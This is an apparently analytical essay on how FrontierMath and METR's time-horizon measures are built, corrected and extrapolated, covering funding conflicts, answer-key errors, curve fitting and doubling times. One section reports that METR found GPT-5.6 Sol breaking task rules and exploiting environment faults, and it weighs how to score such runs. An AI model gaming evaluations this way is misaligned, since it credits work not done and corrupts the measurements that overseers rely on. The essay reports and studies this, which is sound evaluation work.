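The first figure comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, and the June figure comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the last figure and rounds it up to 98% in the text.

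A trend fitted to this table could mislead, because the test changed twice over the period it covers. In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens after noticing that they increasingly ran out. The correction came later, at the point where scores rise from 38% to 88%.

The correction alone could have raised the score substantially. If GPT-5.4 Pro had taken the new version, and the 18 problems it had solved all remained unchanged, it would have scored 44% (18 out of 41) if it failed all 12 repaired problems and 73% if it solved them all. The same model could therefore have gained between 6 and 35 points without improving. Running old models on the corrected problems would show the actual effect, and Epoch promised updated scores when it announced the review.

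Even so, most of the rise is real. On the corrected version, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% in June and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, on the same problems with the same answer key. OpenAI's access doesn't explain the rise either, since Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 88% without access.

With 40 of 41 problems solved, Tier 4 could no longer separate the best models. When OpenAI launched Astra, it said the model "saturates" the tier. Its launch page also quoted Epoch's Greg Burnham, who said, "The story is: end of one era, start of another." The comment describes the result fairly, but it is also an endorsement from the tester in the sponsor's advertisement. A group that wants to look neutral might have published it only in its own newsletter.

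### Problems that nobody has solved

In January 2026, Epoch piloted a successor, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which is a collection of unsolved research questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* credits a grant from Schmidt Sciences for the new collection, so it did not depend on a developer's money. Solutions have to be objects that a computer can check, such as a particular graph or polynomial. That excludes most open questions in mathematics, which call for a general proof. Epoch estimated that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind.

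FrontierMath Erdős, which followed in September, asks for proofs. Its problems come from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogs questions that Paul Erdős posed or popularized. Bloom had criticized the use of his site as a benchmark because many of its problems are obscure and turn out to be easy. For Epoch, he picked 68 of the 652 problems that were still open, choosing those he found most interesting and apparently most difficult.

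*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the test. Each problem is a statement in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model must prove the statement or its negation. It works alone, without internet access, but has a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated no later than 2022. It gets one attempt at each problem, which ends after 72 hours of working time or $300 of spending. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement without extra assumptions.

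Erdős posed the oldest of the problems in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, but 1, 2, 3 does not, because 1 + 2 = 3. Starting at 1 and doubling gives such a set, and the largest of its n numbers is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no fraction, however small, works for every set.

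That solution did not count toward Astra's score because it cost $405. Astra officially solved 2 of 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models that Epoch tested solved none. The benchmark run cost about $20,000. Further attempts with larger budgets cost over $220,000 and raised Astra's total to five problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom also disclose that Epoch initially underestimated Astra's costs. OpenAI hadn't published the model's prices when Epoch ran the test, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts had therefore used well over $500 each. Epoch recalculated every cost and dropped the only solution that had gone over budget, which was first recorded at $405. It could not correct for Astra having paced its work using the wrong costs.

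### Whether the new test is easier to forecast

This test gives better evidence about a single model than the one OpenAI paid for. No developer has private access to the answers, because none existed. There is also no answer key to get wrong, although someone can still translate a problem into Lean incorrectly. Epoch has published the code and reports failures as well as successes. The mathematician Terence Tao had complained that AI companies announce only the problems their models solve, so nobody knows how many they tried.

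It is less satisfactory as a quantity to forecast. Four scores of 0% and one of 3% (plus or minus about 2 points) don't show a trend. The score also depends on things other than the model's mathematical ability. A $300 budget buys more attempts at reasoning when prices fall, and a proof is easier to write in Lean when other people have already translated the theorems it relies on. Burnham cites an earlier Erdős problem, for which an OpenAI model's solution took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code.

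The supply of unsolved problems is also shrinking. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch plans to exclude any problem solved before a new model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. This is the right way to deal with contamination, but it distorts the trend by lowering earlier models' scores. If the 17 solved problems drop out, Astra will score zero on the remaining 51, because it failed or ran over budget on every one of them in its official run. The same will happen to each later model as the problems it solves become public and are removed. A forecaster who uses this method will always compare the newest model with artificially low scores for earlier ones.

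It might work better to forecast how many of the original 68 problems will still be open on a given date. That number is clearly defined, and a computer can verify each solution. But it depends on how much money people spend on the problems and on when companies choose to publish, as OpenAI's October release showed. It can also drop by several at once. Seven of the problems concern one type of number set, so one new idea might solve several of them. Three more are rival answers to the same question, and a proof of any one would settle all three. I would not call this count a replacement for a well-behaved score, and neither does Epoch.

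### Could anyone else have paid?

Epoch defends the original deal by saying that a test of this size needs substantial resources and that it had approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI. It also says that industry sponsors make a benchmark more influential.

The first part deserves to be taken seriously, because hiring dozens of mathematicians is expensive and a philanthropic funder might well have refused or taken too long. But Epoch has not said whom it approached or why they declined, and the sums do not look prohibitive. At $1,000 each, 300 problems cost $300,000. Staff and review would add to that, perhaps several times over. Coefficient Giving's June 2022 grant to Epoch was more than six times the cost of the problems. Other funding was also available, at least once FrontierMath was well known. In March 2025, Coefficient Giving recommended $70,000 for improvements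 to FrontierMath, including a tournament to establish a human baseline, according to Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025). By January 2026, Schmidt Sciences was supporting Open Problems.

More importantly, the defense may explain why Epoch took OpenAI's money, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had to own the problems, receive the solutions and decide when the public would learn of its role. OpenAI may have insisted on these terms, and then Epoch had to weigh them against having no test. But Besiroglu himself thought Epoch should have bargained harder, which only makes sense if better terms were possible.

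There is little reason to keep a test secret once it no longer separates the best models. If Epoch published the Tier 4 problems, outsiders could check the corrections and regrade the answers behind the record scores. But under the terms Epoch described in January 2025, it would need OpenAI's written permission to release the problems OpenAI owns.

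## How METR turns task length into a measure of AI capability

METR tries to avoid having to start a new scale whenever a test saturates, as Epoch had to do with FrontierMath. It times skilled people on a set of computer tasks and runs an AI agent on the same tasks. It then uses the results to calculate the agent's time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

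Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). They later revised the paper as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), adding newer models but keeping the same method.

### The tasks

METR took 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names (3 seconds) |
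| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from example files (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a program that trains a language model run as fast as possible without changing its behavior |

HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. METR wanted its tasks to be realistic rather than as hard as possible. It keeps most of them private to prevent contamination. A program scores every attempt.

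METR added the SWAA tasks to measure older models. GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST and RE-Bench, and a trend that began with GPT-4 in 2023 would have been too short to extrapolate with confidence. Staff wrote the SWAA tasks before seeing any AI attempts, so they couldn't choose tasks that produced a neat trend. Most SWAA tasks take less than 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so METR can't measure horizons between those lengths very precisely.

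### Timing people

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience. They worked on tasks in the same computer environment as the AI agents, while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a special web application, because the usual setup added seconds or tens of seconds to each measurement, too much for a task that takes two seconds.

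Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Only successful attempts count toward a task's length, and people failed almost half of their attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. METR leaves out the failures because many had little to do with the task's length. Some people lacked the expertise, and others quit early because they expected to earn more on the next task. But leaving out failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed the most time are the most likely to give up.

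When several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes (the square root of 30 × 120), while the ordinary average is 75. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt, and METR found that it predicts AI success better.

METR had no successful timed attempt for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated each task's length from less formal trial runs and from the times for similar tasks.

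In RE-Bench, everyone has eight hours to get the best score they can, so METR counts each task as eight hours long. An agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### Scoring the AI agents

METR gave each agent about eight attempts at each task, with the same tools as the people. It counts every attempt as a pass or a failure. Where a task has a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark at human level, so an agent that gets most of the way to that mark still fails.

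GPT-2 can process only a short piece of text at a time, so it could not use METR's scaffold. METR gave it a score of zero on HCAST and RE-Bench without running it. This is a safe assumption because GPT-3, a much stronger model, scored zero when tested.

Some tasks are close variants of each other, such as making a 3×3 crossword and making a 5×5 one. An agent that can do one can probably do the other. METR therefore groups such tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n, so nine related tasks count as much as three unrelated ones.

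### The formula

METR fits a curve to each agent's results that gives its chance of success on a task of any length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. METR already has t for every task, and it finds the values of h and β that best fit the agent's passes and failures. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel out and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

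If the formula uses natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h/t) raised to the power β. Suppose an agent has a horizon h of 60 minutes and β is 1. On a four-hour task, its odds are 60 to 240, or 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance of success. On a 15-minute task, its odds are 60 to 15, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are 4 to 1, and it equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 60 minutes, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes when β is 1 but about 6 minutes when β is 0.6. A lower β makes the curve flatter, so the agent is less reliable on short tasks and more successful on long ones. Its chance of completing the four-hour task rises from 20% to 30%. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a good deal in usefulness.

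The example with β at 1 is close to Kwa and colleagues' result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of their paper. They estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. In the revised version, 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so β is between about 0.8 and 1.

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers. One of the paper's main authors pointed out in a later METR note that, as a result, an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens the curve.

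### From horizons to a doubling time

To find the doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of leading models' horizons against their release dates: log h = a + b × date. The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope, b. Forecasters use the same method for training compute.

Two models are enough for a rough check of the doubling time. GPT-2, from February 2019, has a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has a horizon of 110 minutes. This is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings, in 74 months, so the horizon doubled about every 6.3 months. The fitted line gives a slightly longer doubling time because it also uses the models in between, and o3 was above the trend.

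In the original paper, the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. The revised version, which includes o3, gives 207 days. Both are about seven months.

The slope of the trend line is more reliable than any single horizon. If all of METR's human times were twice too long, every horizon would be twice too high, but the line would be just as steep. In its announcement of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR estimates that even a tenfold error would change the date of a forecast by only about two years, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months. But this assumes that the error is the same for short and long tasks.

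In the same paper that introduced METR's measure, Kwa and colleagues used the line to forecast when AI could complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Going from one-hour tasks to month-long ones takes 7.4 doublings, or a little over four years. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025, the forecast date is mid-2029. Their own range in the first version was late 2028 to early 2031.

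### Why human time suits forecasting

Readers who know nothing about HCAST still know roughly what an hour of work is. Human time also lets us compare very different tasks, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls it a "common currency". Since a task can always be longer, the same unit works for GPT-2's 2 seconds and for Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which is 21,600 times as long.

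METR's approach comes from item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, so ability is measured in arbitrary units. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it, which lets it express an AI agent's ability in hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this step the key idea of METR's plot.

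Task length only works as a measure of AI capability if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On average they are, and in METR's original data the logarithm of the time people take explains about 80% of the variation in AI success rates. But there are exceptions in both directions. For example, AI models often fail simple spatial puzzles that people solve at once.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, also found that among tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

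One possible reason is that much of the time people spend on short tasks has little to do with how difficult the tasks are. METR staff watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions, which an AI agent does almost instantly, or working out how to submit an answer.

### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though it is often mistaken for how long the model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent can also run for much longer than its time horizon, as in the MirrorCode run, which had a running time of 19 days. Repeating a task does not make it longer. A thousand one-hour math problems still count as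 a one-hour task because a thousand people could divide them up.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of completing a particular task can be much higher or lower. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again after a failure would therefore often be pointless.

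The time horizon also depends on who is timed. METR's tasks need little background knowledge, and the people it timed were new to them. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity on a few real problems from one of METR's own software projects. A staff member who maintained the code solved one in 5 minutes, while an outside contractor took 81. The contractors generally took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of work for a capable newcomer, which an experienced employee might finish in 20 minutes.

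The number applies mainly to software work. METR later found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.

Even within software, METR's tasks have fewer complications than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues counted how many of 16 complications each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, such as a changing environment or mistakes that can't be undone. The average was 3.2, while writing a good research paper would involve between 9 and 15. Each extra complication lowered the AI success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. Success on the more complicated tasks was lower but rose at a similar rate over time.

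Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the unrealistic tasks and to what he considers a small and biased sample of people. He concludes that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He is right, and METR agrees, that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI model can do a day's work at a real job. But the tasks don't have to resemble a whole job to show that models released in 2025 could do much more than those released in 2023. His criticism applies more to careless uses of the graph than to the measurements.

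Another complaint, from Gary Marcus in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, is that 50% success is a low bar and shows little about reliability. This is a fair point about practical use, since an employer would rarely accept a worker who failed half the time. But METR can't simply raise the bar to 99%. In its note, METR estimates that this would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in well under 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would get a 99% horizon of zero.

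### New tasks in January 2026

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which uses the same formula with a revised set of tasks (METR, 2026). METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and changed the instructions or human times of 53, bringing the total to 228. It also switched to Inspect, a widely used testing program from the UK AI Security Institute, but found that this made little difference to the results.

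The new tasks changed the horizons of models that had not changed at all.

| Model | Horizon on the original tasks (minutes) | Horizon on the revised tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

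Most of the changes are within the original margins of error, but the estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up, which makes recent progress look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and admits that this slightly changes what it is estimating. The unit is still human minutes, but the tasks that take people an hour are now a somewhat different set.

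METR reran only 14 of 33 models on the new tasks. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold. The long trend line therefore uses horizons from the original tasks for these three models and from the revised tasks for later ones.

### Where the ceiling comes back

The revision more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31, and the rest are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts set the times for 29% of the tasks in the whole set. The horizons of the strongest models therefore depend largely on estimates of how long people would take.

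METR also needs long tasks to measure strong models at all. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both easy tasks that a model can solve and hard ones that it can't, to place the model's ability between them. If a model solves nearly everything, METR has no good way to tell how much more it could do.

Suppose all 31 long tasks took exactly eight hours and β is 1. A model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 83% of them, or about 26. A model with an 80-hour horizon would succeed on 91%, or about 28. METR would have to distinguish the two horizons by a difference of two or three tasks, which a few faulty tasks or wrong time estimates could hide.

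This is why the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. METR can keep using hours of human time as its unit as models improve, but it has to keep writing longer tasks to do so.

The longer tasks came in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended.

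## How far METR's trend depends on METR's choices

To draw its trend line, METR had to decide which tasks to include, which people to time on them, what curve to fit, and how to score an agent that broke the rules. Other reasonable choices could easily have cut one model's time horizon by a third or more, but would have changed the doubling time much less, at least over the whole period since 2019.

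Most of the detailed checks use the tasks from before November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest official measurement.

### One model's horizon

In March 2026, METR published a note on how its horizons would change if it used other methods. The main example was Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. METR had roughly 230 tasks in 80 families, and few were hard enough to find the limit of the model's ability.

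| Method | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

Even the lowest value in the table falls just inside METR's 95% confidence interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. But all the alternatives are lower than METR's headline figure of 12 hours, so that figure is probably too high.

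METR wrote the note after correcting an error. Its software had penalized steep slopes when fitting a curve to an agent's results. Statisticians call this regularization and use it to stop a formula from following chance variation too closely. METR had no good reason to favor flatter curves, and on 3 March it made the penalty too small to matter.

The penalty had flattened the fitted curves, which raised strong models' estimated horizons and lowered weak models'. Most of METR's tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the results constrain its curve mainly at short task lengths. A flatter curve then falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the horizon. For a weak model, most of the tasks are longer than its horizon, so flattening the curve lowers the horizon. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less.

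### Why extra successes lowered the horizon

METR also recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had succeeded at every task that takes people less than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change can only raise the model's scores. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

This happened because METR's curve has a single slope, β, for everything from one-second tasks to 30-hour ones. The slope determines both how rarely the agent should fail very easy tasks and how fast its success rate drops on hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been trivial for it. Such failures would be very unlikely under a steep curve, so a fairly flat curve fits the real results best. Without those failures, a steeper curve fits better.

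The horizons in METR's note imply that β, the steepness of the success curve, rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. On a one-minute task, the flatter curve gives about one failure in 50 attempts, and the steeper curve about one in 300. The curves cross at around five hours, where both give a 62% chance of success. On longer tasks the flatter curve is higher, so it falls to 50% at 12 hours instead of 9, and gives 40% for a 24-hour task instead of 29%.

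More results on very long tasks would show which curve is right for them, but METR had no tasks over 30 hours. As a result, the model's failures on tasks of a few minutes affected the estimate of how well it would do on a full day's work. This is a defect in the method, although it made a substantial difference only for Claude Opus 4.6.

METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the results, including curves that allow for occasional slips and a simple rolling average. Across these methods, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied about 1.5-fold and its 80% horizon twofold. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the agent's results on it from the others. The most accurate method used the same slope for every AI model. Nguyen and Fithian later found that this method beat METR's standard one on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. The method that did best in METR's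 own test therefore gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below the headline figure.

The 80% horizon is even less certain, because tasks that take people the same time can differ enormously in difficulty for AI. METR estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data estimated each task's difficulty separately from its length. It put the horizon at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but at less than one minute for a task picked at random, because some tasks are far harder than is typical for their length. A statistician who works with METR built a similar statistical model, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's estimates.

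### Public tasks and uncertain human times

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks in the revised set. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%.

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts at four of the RE-Bench tasks, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had succeeded in between 0% and 50%. The size of the jump raises the suspicion of contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. These tasks ask the agent to optimize a program or a training method, and Claude Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks of this kind. METR's explanation is plausible, though it relies partly on Anthropic's word. Whatever the cause, a handful of the 228 tasks added nearly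 five hours to the horizon.

The human times are another weak point. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where nobody completed a task and a researcher had to guess, 80% of the guesses are within a factor of four.

These errors are likely to make the longest listed times too long on average. Suppose two tasks each take a typical professional eight hours, but METR lists one at four hours and the other at 16. The overestimated task ends up among the longest in the set, where it strongly influences the best models' horizons, and a model that completes it gets too much credit.

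Because METR doesn't know the true human times, it added more random error to the times it had, measured how much the horizon rose, and extended that relationship backward to estimate the horizon with no error. This gave 7 hours 38 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate is rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. In a simpler check, METR counted every task over eight hours as exactly eight, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

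Other reasonable choices would raise the horizon. METR (2026) estimates that replacing the geometric mean of people's times with an ordinary average would lengthen those times by about 25%. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous outsider ErnestScribbler (2026) took into account the failed human attempts that METR leaves out and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

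The testing software also affects the measured horizons. Before METR switched to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and the new software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Some of this is chance variation between runs, and the changes went in both directions, so they are unlikely to change the trend much. But they are larger than many of the gaps between rival models that people discuss when new scores come out. In its January note, METR says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

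### How to count runs that break the rules

A scoring rule can matter more than any of these choices. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected it breaking task rules or exploiting faults in the test environment more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

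Counting these runs as failures makes sense for judging whether the agent will do the job it was given. It is less suitable for measuring ability, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do. When METR left them out, it had no results for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

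These options give very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the standard rule, its time horizon was slightly shorter than that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released more than four months earlier. Under the most generous rule, its horizon was over 20 times as long. That gap equals 4.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress even at the fastest doubling time METR published in January.

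METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to interpret a poor measurement. But if METR uses the trend to decide which result is believable, that result is no longer independent evidence for the trend.

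OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post, because METR had received confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information.

### The doubling time depends on the starting year

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods. This table adds the yearly growth that each one implies.

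| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time for the whole period didn't change, partly because the revision still uses the original tasks for the oldest models. For the period since 2023, the revision shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, mainly because it lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones.

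The trend's starting year affects forecasts more than most of the choices about a single model's horizon. Going from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours, a month of human work, would take 3.8 doublings. The horizon would reach 167 hours in January 2027 at the rate since 2024, or in February 2028 at the rate since 2019. Starting from the model's private-task horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours would delay these dates by only two and five months, respectively.

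METR's January figures predate the correction for regularization, which would lengthen the recent doubling time slightly. Cutting the newest model's horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. Over the roughly 22 months covered by the shortest fit, that would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 93.

Errors in a model's estimated horizon also change the doubling time by a smaller percentage when the comparison covers a longer period. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon spans a twelvefold range. If that model is compared with GPT-2 alone, the doubling time is 6.4 months at the low end of the interval and 5.0 months at the high end. If it is compared with GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, the doubling time is 3.5 months at the low end and 2.2 months at the high end.

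ErnestScribbler tested the doubling time more thoroughly. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, so the reanalysis added the uncertainty from researchers' guesses, failed attempts and small numbers of attempts. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. AI wrote nearly all the reanalysis code, but the code is public.

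This also weakens Witkin's complaint about the people METR timed, because a similar error on every task would hardly change the trend's slope.

The slope would change if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short. If the longest tasks really take an ordinary professional twice as long as METR's figures, but the times for short tasks are right, the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would be 8.5 doublings instead of 7.5, and the doubling time would be about 12% shorter. Random errors in the longest times have the opposite effect, because they make those tasks look too long. METR acknowledges that systematic errors in the long tasks could have led it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

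### Whether progress really accelerated

In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues found that growth from 2023 to 2025, measured without the very short tasks, was within 11% of the rate since 2019. This was little sign of a change in pace, although they already thought it possible that growth had been faster in 2024. The evidence for acceleration grew stronger as METR added later models.

Errors in the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 are very unlikely to account for all of the speed-up in METR's trend. Assuming the estimate of 5 minutes for GPT-4o is about right, Claude Opus 4.6 would have reached only about 40 minutes if horizons had kept doubling every seven months. None of METR's alternative methods gives an estimate close to that.

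A more serious problem is that Nguyen and Fithian found longer tasks to be hardly more difficult for AI in the range from 2 to 30 minutes. A model therefore needs to improve only slightly for its horizon to rise from 2 to 30 minutes, which is almost four doublings. Leading models were still in this range in 2024, so part of the rapid growth since then may have required little improvement. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially, and their statistical model does not use release dates.

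Epoch AI also found an acceleration in several other capability measures, beginning around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It warns that most of its evidence comes from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

The evidence for a further acceleration in early 2026 is weaker. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the two estimates are too uncertain to show that growth had sped up. Lee concluded that the apparent jump could be a statistical artifact, and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

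Even perfect measurements of past models would not settle how the trend will continue. The Bayesian reanalysis fitted four trends to METR's revised data, which then ended with GPT-5.2. One was a steady exponential, two kept accelerating, and one leveled off. All four fitted about equally well. The trend that leveled off almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the others all reached it eventually. Adding older models from METR's data did not clearly settle which trend was best. Forecasters who extend the exponential are therefore making an assumption that is consistent with METR's data but not proven by them.

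### Other kinds of work

All these checks keep METR's choice of subject, mainly software. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from public scores on nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's own software tasks fell in the middle of this group.

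The much shorter horizons for operating a computer through its screen grew at a similar rate. If such a horizon is 50 times shorter and doubles every four months, it is nearly two years behind. Poor mouse control may explain part of the difference. The paper for OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

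METR had to estimate many of the inputs. For one mathematics test, a METR researcher estimated the human times from the exam's three-hour limit and his own experience of taking it. Some benchmarks published only an overall score, so METR assumed that success fell with task length as fast as on its own tasks. I would not rely on the exact doubling time for any one of these benchmarks. But several tests that other people built show rapid growth, and METR found no clear case of slower-than-exponential growth.

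However, people tend to build benchmarks for skills that AI models may soon acquire, and they favor tasks that a computer can score cheaply, so benchmarks are not a random sample of human work. METR points out that nursing and management, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these tests mostly leave out. Horizons also appear far shorter in actual research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts them at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, at 80% success.

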